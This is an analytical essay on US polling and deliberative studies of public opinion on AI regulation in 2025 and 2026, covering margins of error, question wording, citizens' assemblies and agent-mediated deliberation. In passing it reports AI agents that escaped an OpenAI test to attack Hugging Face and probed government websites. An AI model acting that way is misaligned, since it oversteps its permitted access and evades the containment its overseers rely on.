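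The three measures in most surveys are poorly suited to preventing attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The agents attacked from inside OpenAI's own test, so limiting which customers could use them or releasing them in stages would not have helped. A safety review just before release could have come too late. Preventing such an attack requires a company to isolate its models properly during testing, and pollsters would have to explain this before asking about it.

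### Standards, pace and the source of the danger

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The 86% who supported independent safety standards did so "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. This looks like a harder test than Verasight's question in June, which found 89% support for independent review but mentioned no drawback. However, slower development is a drawback only for people who want AI to develop quickly, and few did. Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do:

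- 47% said they should slow down.
- 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.
- 14% said they should keep the current pace.
- 5% said they should speed up.

The last two figures come from a report by the Egyptian news site elbalad.news, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. So most respondents may have seen the supposed cost of safety standards as another reason to support them. A cost such as higher prices or a delayed medical tool would have tested their support better.

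Other polls found more support for a pause than the 30% who wanted companies to stop, but their questions differed. In the September poll for Politico, which offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% of Americans wanted a pause. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause in the survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which let people support several approaches at once. Quinnipiac offered a slowdown as a separate option, which probably attracted many people who would otherwise have chosen a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, similarly reports that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it.

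The four answer options in Quinnipiac's poll also allow the results to be summarised in different ways. Claims Journal reported that nearly eight in ten people favoured slowing or stopping development, but it would be equally accurate to report that two-thirds chose an option other than stopping.

When Quinnipiac asked respondents which threat concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse was the bigger worry even after two months of news about agents that had escaped from a test. The difference matters for policy because access restrictions mainly address misuse, not escapes, which are failures inside the company. Comparing the two groups' answers to the question on pace would show whether people who fear different threats also want different policies.

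### Workers, age and party

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a panel recruited by random sampling. The margin of error was 2.9 points. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 8% said it was developing too slowly, and roughly a quarter said the pace was about right.

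About eight in ten people in this poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting American workers, according to the Los Angeles Times. Loss of control therefore did not clearly outrank job loss as a priority, even in a month full of news about escaped agents. But respondents could rate every goal as very important, so the poll can't show which they would have put first.

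Younger people were more likely to say AI was developing too fast, with 70% of adults under 30 holding this view compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). In Verasight's June survey, however, the oldest respondents had been the most supportive of independent review. Worry about jobs could explain the contrast, since someone who fears for their career may want slower development without caring much about safety tests. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of the youngest generation expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of baby boomers.

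Another Harris poll, for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, MediaPost reported on 2 October. The word "bipartisan" probably raised support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. People in the last group may accept an agency that neither party controls, but some may dislike having politicians from both parties run it. A question about a "federal agency" would better measure support for government regulation.

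Differences in format continued to affect results later in the autumn. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published on 16 November, compares five recent surveys. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Roser points out that many people choose a middle answer when one is available, which reduces the share reporting a positive view. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones. The negative lean in American opinion therefore seems well established, although no single percentage describes it.

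### Comparing answers to the same question

To find out whether the attacks changed public opinion, pollsters have to compare the autumn answers with earlier answers to the same question. Chance affects both polls, so the margin of error for a change is larger than for either result alone. For two random samples of 1,000 people and results near 50%, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 0.044, or 4.4 points. A rise from 50% to 54% could happen by chance even if nobody changed their mind.

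Weighting increases the margin further. Quinnipiac reports 3.3 points for a March poll of 1,397 adults and 3.5 points for the September one, so the margin for a change near 50% is √(3.3² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.8 points. Quinnipiac University had already asked in March, and in one case in April 2025, about two subjects that it returned to in September:

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
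| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| AI will do more good than harm in my day-to-day life | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion on AI's effect | 18% | 11% | 13% |
| Oppose an AI data centre in my community | – | 65% | 72% |

The share expecting more harm than good fell by 2 points between March and September, but given the margin of error, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. Pessimism may therefore have increased slightly, but a rise as large as the previous year's is very unlikely.

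That earlier rise, from 44% to 55%, happened before the attacks. Part of it came from people who had previously given no opinion. Among those who gave one, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%. The share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities also rose, from 56% to 70%. Trust in AI-generated information hardly changed. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), 75% trusted it only some of the time or hardly ever, compared with 76% in March 2026.

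A question about day-to-day life is also a poor way to measure how an attack on a software company affected opinion. Someone could read about the Hugging Face attack, become much more worried about a future catastrophe and still expect AI to be useful for writing emails. Quinnipiac's September poll included a more relevant question, and 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But the March release reports no such question and none about independent safety standards, so neither the 73% nor the 86% can be used to measure a change.

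Other evidence suggests that worry about serious risks was growing. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". This is compatible with Quinnipiac's stable result, since people can find the risks more serious without expecting more harm in their own lives. It also suggests that pollsters looking for change should ask how strongly people feel, because opinion can move from "somewhat serious" to "very serious" while the total share who are worried stays the same.

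### Data centres and the timing of change

Opposition to local data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, rose by 7 points between Quinnipiac's polls. That exceeds the margin of about 4.5 points for percentages of this size, so opinion probably changed. The rise alone doesn't show that the attacks turned people against the AI industry.

The 12-point rise in the Annenberg panel suggests a different explanation. The second round of interviews ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible for the attack (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The rise that Quinnipiac found could therefore have happened entirely before the public knew what the agents had done.

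People also oppose data centres for reasons unrelated to escaped agents. In March, Quinnipiac gave opponents a list of three reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Safety was not on the list, so these figures don't measure how many opponents were also concerned about it. But electricity prices were rising, and WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that candidates' positions on data centres had become an election issue. In September, 55% of Republicans, 76% of independents and 85% of Democrats opposed a data centre in their community.

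Views on regulation, by contrast, were "essentially unchanged since March", the analyst Shawn Patterson Jr. says in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*. A third round of interviews with the same panel would be a good test of the attacks' effect, because it could show who had changed their minds since July.

### How different questions can create a trend

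Comparing polls by different companies is riskier. There is no earlier AP-NORC result on the pace of AI to compare with the new one, but other pollsters had asked about pace before the attacks. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Fox News poll from January. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports a YouGov poll for The Economist from May.

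| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, voters | January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Economist/YouGov, Americans | May 2026 | 71% | – | – |
| AP-NORC, adults | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The September figure was 5 points higher than January's and 7 points lower than May's. Differences in the samples, answer options and wording could easily account for gaps of this size, so neither comparison is good evidence that the attacks had alarmed the public or that people had relaxed.

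The older polls mainly show that support for safety measures was already high. In September 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress found that 76% of adults wanted companies to be required to prove their systems were safe before releasing them, 12% did not and 12% were unsure. Excluding those without an opinion, support was 86% in Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) and 91% on Quinnipiac's question about standards, but the questions differ too much to treat the gap as a change. Another 2025 survey, by Gallup, found that 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, which leaves almost no room for an attack to increase support.

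### Why the polls are not an experiment

An experiment could isolate the effect of the attack on Hugging Face by telling only a random half of the sample about it, but real news reaches everyone at once, along with other news. By late September, Americans had also heard about Amodei's essay, the researcher's resignation, the OpenAI agents that had probed government websites and the limited release of GPT-6 Astra. If concern had risen sharply since March, pollsters could not have said how much of the rise was due to the attack and how much to Amodei's call for a slowdown. People who would have ignored a report about agents might still have noticed the head of an AI company asking for slower progress.

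The White House accord is easier to rule out as an influence on two of the polls, because Quinnipiac finished interviewing on 27 September and AP-NORC on 28 September, before Trump announced the accord on the 29th. News stories presented the results alongside the accord because both appeared at about the same time, but the 86% who wanted standards had not yet heard that companies would promise voluntary ones. That promise might have satisfied some of them and made others want binding rules even more.

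Opinion was also changing before the attacks, so simply comparing polls from before and after them is misleading. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had become less favorable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. If the public was already becoming more negative each month, a September poll would have been more negative than a March one even without the attacks. To estimate this trend, pollsters need to have asked the same question at least twice before an event, and most questions about regulating AI are too new for that.

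Trump's rejection of calls for more regulation could also have made some Republicans less willing to support it and some Democrats more willing. These shifts could cancel out in the national figure. But the parties already differed before July. In March, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. A gap between the parties in September is therefore not evidence that Trump's response to the attacks created it.

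For *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August. They could compare people who answered before OpenAI's role became known with people who answered afterwards, which might come closer to an experiment. With 2,577 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about 2.7 points, before allowing for weighting.

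People who answered late may differ from those who answered early, because survey companies often spend the last days looking for people from underrepresented groups. Many of the late respondents would also not have heard the news. But only two or three weeks would separate the groups, so Amodei's essay and the other events of September could not have influenced either group. The comparison would show only an immediate reaction, and people may have needed time to decide what the attack meant for policy.

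### Competing with China

Many Americans who supported caution also cared about competing with China. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted independent standards for AI even if they slowed development, and 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China in AI. At least 55% (86 + 69 − 100) must therefore have held both views. The two goals can both be met if the United States has a large enough lead to slow down and remain ahead, or if both countries agree to slow down. Some respondents may also not have thought about what to do if the goals conflict.

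In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of respondents said competing with other countries such as China was extremely or very important, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. AP-NORC's stricter answer options probably explain much of the difference from Quinnipiac's 69%, since people who consider competition somewhat important may count toward Quinnipiac's figure but not AP-NORC's. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition highly.

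Claims Journal notes that Quinnipiac's poll does not show how people would rank competition with China against safety. In the poll, 81% put safety before innovation, but innovation is a vaguer and less threatening reason to hurry than a foreign rival. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News survey from before the attacks that did mention China. Eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to managing risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

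The wording slightly favored caution because the careful option did not mention that China might take the lead. More people might have chosen speed if it had. Still, the result suggests that most Americans already preferred caution to a race in December 2025, seven months before the attack on Hugging Face.

It is less clear whether people who want stricter AI rules would vote accordingly. WSHU reports that nearly three-quarters of voters in the Quinnipiac poll said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails. But respondents knew nothing else about this candidate, while real candidates also have parties and positions on taxes and immigration. And 39% trust neither party on AI, so many people who want stricter rules may not know which candidate would deliver them.

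## Preferences after briefing and discussion

The autumn polls recorded opinions based on whatever news people had seen. Other researchers give people a briefing, arguments from both sides or a chance to discuss the question before asking for their views. If people support testing or restricted access only because they haven't heard the drawbacks, their support should fall once they do.

### Ten arguments about testing

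The Program for Public Consultation (PPC), a research group at the University of Maryland, takes respondents through roughly what a legislator would go through before a vote. In February 2024, 3,610 registered US voters from an opt-in panel completed the questionnaire published as the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The part on pre-deployment testing had five steps:

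1. Respondents read about AI's benefits and the harm it had done or might do. The text mentioned attacks on energy grids and programs that escape human control, and added that some experts consider these fears exaggerated.
2. They read that a government can either act after a product has harmed people or try to prevent the harm, as it does with new drugs.
3. They read the proposal. New AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, would have to pass tests before general use. The government or an independent body would check them for legal compliance, data security and bias, and would not approve a program that failed.
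4. They rated five arguments for the proposal and five against it, in alternating order.
5. They rated the proposal's acceptability from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and then said whether they favoured or opposed it.

In the end, 81% were in favour, including 88% of Democrats, 76% of Republicans and 71% of independents. This was in early 2024, and the briefing introduced ChatGPT as a new program. The tests would also have covered decision-making software, such as programs that score loan applicants, rather than frontier models. Such software need not be very capable, and the tests would not have checked it for skill at cyberattacks or designing viruses.

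The arguments for testing convinced between 81% and 87% of respondents. The five arguments against it did worse, but four still convinced a majority. When the Program for Public Consultation repeated the exercise with 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, all five arguments against testing were more convincing than before (*Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

| Argument against testing | Convincing, 2024 | Convincing, 2025 |
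|---|---|---|
| Government should wait for clear evidence of a problem, because caution hurts innovation | 51% | 60% |
| Industry can develop its own tests faster | 59% | 64% |
| The law already makes companies liable for harm | 56% | 62% |
| Companies have a commercial interest in fixing problems | 49% | 59% |
| Officials could build their political bias into the tests | 66% | 69% |

In 2024, at least 47% of respondents (66 + 81 − 100) favoured the testing proposal and also found the objection about political bias convincing.

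The ratings also show signs of acquiescence bias. In 2024, 86% of respondents found it convincing that the government has a duty to prevent harm in advance, and 51% found it convincing that it should step in only after a problem has occurred. At least 37% therefore found both arguments convincing, though some of them may have seen merit in each.

About 70% rated the proposal above 5 on the acceptability scale, so at least one respondent in ten favoured it while considering it just tolerable or worse.

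### Whether the briefing changed anything

Support for the proposal fell only slightly between the two surveys, from 81% to 79%, but Republican support rose from 76% to 84% while Democratic support fell from 88% to 81%. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president between the surveys, and people may trust government tests more when their own party is in charge of them. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 results for Democrats were consistent with this. However, PPC had also switched to different panels and from registered voters to all adults, which could explain part of the shift.

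PPC asked for a recommendation only at the end and had no comparison group that didn't read the briefing, so the surveys can't show how many people changed their minds.

PPC's more recent work allows a rough comparison. In May and June 2026, it surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 politically competitive states and 28 congressional districts. The questions, published in PPC's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), described the same kind of test in a few lines, with no briefing or arguments. Support ranged from 71% to 85% across these places, according to PPC's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). In a national survey that February, 78% were in favour.

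These figures are close to the 79% and 81% among briefed respondents. Ten arguments and a 20-minute questionnaire apparently made little difference to the overall result, although the surveys differed in place, date and wording. Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation (PPC), says in a PPC press release that Americans are wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI.

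Respondents might have been less favourable if the Program for Public Consultation (PPC) had written the arguments differently. Experts from both sides reviewed the text, according to PPC's 2024 report, and the opponents got the last word. But two of the arguments for testing described real victims: people evicted after a program wrongly accused them of benefit fraud, and patients whose insurers used AI to reject their claims. The arguments against testing had no comparable story, such as a patient who dies while a better diagnostic program awaits approval. In 2024, 54% of respondents found the argument about the fraud program "very convincing", more than for any other argument.

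PPC came closest to asking about frontier models with a proposed treaty on "large-scale AI programs", under which an international agency would inspect projects and ensure that humans could always shut the programs down. Respondents in 2024 read that more than half of AI experts in a survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction. They also read that other experts found such fears unrealistic. The treaty got 77% support, slightly less than the proposal to test software for loans and hiring. The treaty addressed a far worse threat, but it also required more of the United States, which would have to admit foreign inspectors. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the threat.

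### Dividing a budget with AI agents

Respondents in PPC's surveys read arguments but could not answer back. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 Americans take part in discussions, though not with other people. Each participant went through three processes in random order:

- **Direct discussion:** the participant debated with four AI agents, each playing an invented person with a life story.
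- **Representation by an agent:** an AI agent interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf in a discussion with other agents.
- **A single AI:** one AI system interviewed the participant, read four invented interviews and wrote the policy alone.

In each process the task was to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic drawn at random from six. For AI in biological research, the priorities were:

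| Priority | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Developers are responsible when others use their AI to create bioweapons |
| Freedom | Scientists can use AI without tight restrictions and red tape |
| Innovation | Companies and governments develop AI to find new treatments |
| Restrictions | Tight limits on using AI in biological research make bioweapons harder to create |

The last priority restricts access to a field of research, not to a particular model. The cybersecurity topic included certification of companies' AI, which resembles pre-deployment testing. None of the six topics included staged release.

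The word "budget" is a little misleading, since letting scientists work without red tape costs almost nothing. The shares are better understood as weights. The shares are also ambiguous. Someone who splits the money between freedom and restrictions may want strict rules for a few dangerous experiments, or may be undecided.

Participants divided the budget before and after each process. Their allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after an agent represented them. If the researchers measured change as they measured differences between budgets elsewhere in the paper, moving 15% of the budget from one priority to another counts as a 15-point change.

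Part of this movement could be noise. Few people could exactly reproduce an unfamiliar four-way split several minutes later, even if nobody had tried to persuade them, and the experiment had no group that simply answered twice. Noise can't easily explain why direct discussion moved people more than representation did, but that difference was only 1.5 points. The main results combine all six topics, so they don't show whether people wanted more or fewer restrictions on biological research afterwards. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their simple task makes changes in the group's overall decision hard to detect.

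Participants preferred to speak for themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average satisfaction was 7.6 with direct discussion, 6.9 with representation and 6.1 with the single AI. They considered direct discussion and representation about equally fair, and both fairer than the single AI.

According to the abstract, representation by an agent recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from one of three satisfaction measures. The same calculation gives about 58% when participants compared the processes directly (0.33 ÷ 0.57, in standardised units) and 40% for ratings given during the discussions (0.08 ÷ 0.20). The three processes rank in the same order on every measure, but how close agents come to direct participation depends on the measure. All eight researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models, and they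 present agents as a way to collect public input on AI policy.

Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether people reached a better-informed view, because a persuasive AI could mislead someone who enjoys the conversation.

### Why drafting rules was easy and dividing money was not

Anthis and colleagues chose the budget task because an earlier version produced too little disagreement. In that version, AI agents representing invented people drafted rules for swarms, which are large groups of agents that work together. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest permitted point because the agents agreed so readily.

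Each discussion had five agents playing invented people, and each policy could contain up to ten rules, so a group could include every member's favourite rule. In 90% of cases, the invented person later found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy. They also found it in 69% of policies by groups they had not joined, which suggests that many had wanted much the same thing from the start. Over 900 of the policies required human approval for some actions, but people can agree on such a rule while disagreeing about which actions it should cover.

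A fixed budget removes this option. If one person wants 60% for restrictions and another wants 10%, no division satisfies both, and every percentage point added to restrictions comes from another priority. Forced trade-offs in ordinary surveys work the same way.

However, language models played every participant in the drafting exercise, and they may agree more readily than the people they imitate. Real citizens might have argued at length over who counts as a human supervisor.

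The simulations also showed that the design of a discussion can affect its outcome. In one set, the final budget matched an invented person's wishes with an average score of 75 out of 100 when that person had an agent in the group, and 69 when they did not. Instructing the agent to state its preferences in numbers raised the score by about 2.5 points, and having it speak last instead of first raised it by almost 2. Someone who knew this could gain an unfair advantage. In the human experiment, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation, and one complained that their agent "was steamrolled".

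The researchers also had to discard 53 of 6,000 simulated discussions because company restrictions led a model to refuse to talk about biological research. Such restrictions may limit what citizens can discuss if they use commercial AI models to debate how tightly companies should restrict those models.

Weinberg (2026) argues that governments are not well prepared for such problems. His article for the Carnegie Endowment, *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, says that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern discussions that rely on AI.

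### The influence of the organisers

People's views after a briefing can depend a lot on the speaker, as a talk at Harvard in March 2026 shows. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superhuman AI could kill everyone. A Harvard physicist who had collected counterarguments beforehand then raised them in about 35 minutes of questioning, and the audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

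The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the effect look larger than it was, because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one of them.

People who had known little about the subject changed most. Nine of these 15 respondents raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. These groups are very small, but the pattern makes sense, since an argument has more effect on someone who has never heard it or the replies to it. Most people are closer to the newcomers than to the experts, so a one-sided briefing would influence the public more than it would influence experts.

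Soares had a stake in the result because he gave the talk and co-wrote both the study and the book on which the talk was based. The survey was anonymous, but some people may still have given the answer they thought was expected. Attendees also did not say what they wanted governments to do, except on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% agreed that it should, and afterwards 96% did. In a 2023 national poll, 70% agreed, so the audience was not typical of the public even before the talk.

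Organisers can also influence results by deciding what people may discuss. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried to limit this in June 2023 by letting 1,000 Americans add their own statements to a list. Participants saw two statements at a time, each completing a sentence about making AI safe, and picked the one that mattered more to them. According to the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote the other 44, including all of the top five. If authorship had made no difference to the ranking, the chance of this would have been about 3 in 1,000.

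The organisers had prepared for questions about specific risks, but participants cared more about who oversees AI and whether people understand it. The most popular statement was a warning against relying too heavily on something people don't understand. Some successful statements were hard to rank low, though. For example, the statement that AI should be "used to help (not hurt) people" wins against almost any practical proposal.

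The organisers still controlled the list of statements and removed those they thought nobody could act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". Someone who wanted to halt development therefore could not put that view to the other participants, although large minorities have since chosen a pause when pollsters offered one. The finding that people want good oversight partly reflects which statements the organisers kept.

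Most participants received no briefing and never met, so the process was more like a large ranking exercise than a discussion. Only six volunteers later talked with OpenAI, which had promised to consider the findings. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed to be evaluated more thoroughly, but in its published response it mostly described work it was already doing and did not promise to change how it released models.

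### Citizens' assemblies and the people who attend them

In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen people chosen partly by lot spend several days hearing from experts and drafting recommendations. The University of Geneva and the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held one in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of how the organisers went from 7,000 invitations to 40 participants.

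The Swiss statistical office drew the 7,000 addresses at random. Of the people invited, 734 completed a questionnaire, and 177 of these (2.5% of everyone invited) were willing to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 of these volunteers, adjusting the odds so that the group resembled the population in age, sex, education and political views.

About 49% of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of all questionnaire respondents, and 7% placed themselves clearly on the right, compared with 11%. The draw reduced the share with a university-level education to 37.5%, below the figure for all respondents, but only partly corrected the underrepresentation of the right.

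These comparisons start with the 734 people who replied, so they leave out the 90% who did not. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little about AI. A weighted draw can't correct for this unless the organisers know how interested in AI the 6,266 people who did not reply were.

The assembly produced 20 proposals on five issues: the role of the state, education, work, the labelling of human and AI creations, and responsible practices. None of the five was about releasing frontier models. Before the assembly, 81% of survey respondents were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as cyberattacks, and 63% about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. Members called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself and for action against cybercrime, but they apparently did not propose rules on who may use a model or when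 a company may release it. Four days may be too short for people to learn about such rules unless an expert brings them up.

The assembly, which a research university organised, also recommended long-term funding for research. Members may well have wanted this regardless of who organised it, since 57% of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% who trusted technology companies. But people would have been suspicious if an assembly hosted by a technology company had recommended subsidies for the industry, and a similar concern applies here.

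A deliberative poll is larger and measures opinion before and after the discussion. Stanford University held one in October 2025 with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. It compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people to separate the effect of the discussion from changes that would have happened anyway. But *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions in areas such as hiring and housing, not generative AI.

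No assembly or deliberative poll in 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked ordinary citizens who should have access to frontier models or whether companies should release them in stages. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab runs a forum with technology companies, including Microsoft and DoorDash, but it is about how AI agents should behave. In Scotland, 99 people attended a one-day stakeholder meeting in spring 2026, and the organisers then recommended a citizens' assembly to give the public a voice (University of Edinburgh, *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*).

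### Whether an informed preference is better evidence

The case for measuring informed preferences is strongest on the topics people know least about. Respondents often have gaps in their knowledge of how AI causes harm, and more than half of Verasight's sample had no opinion on the dispute about Anthropic's model. A briefing gives such people information on which to base an opinion. It can also show whether support holds after respondents hear the main objections, as it did for testing decision-making software in PPC's surveys. Opponents of testing therefore can't say that people favour it only because they haven't heard the arguments against it.

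It is less clear that a briefed group still represents the public. After four days with experts, assembly members know things that their neighbours don't. That is the purpose of the exercise, but it also makes them less typical. With only 40 members, even a perfectly random assembly would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Members also influence one another, so one persuasive person could change the outcome. A second assembly with the same programme and different members would show how much of the result was due to chance.

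An experiment could test the objection about who writes the briefing. A pollster could ask 4,000 people what a company should do with a model that finds security flaws in almost any software, after randomly dividing them into four equal groups. One group would get no briefing, one a text by supporters of restricted access, one a text by opponents, and one both texts. The margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 4 points. If the two one-sided texts led to similar answers, the choice of author would matter little. If the answers were very different, anyone reporting an "informed" preference would have to say who wrote the briefing. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the briefings' effects had lasted.
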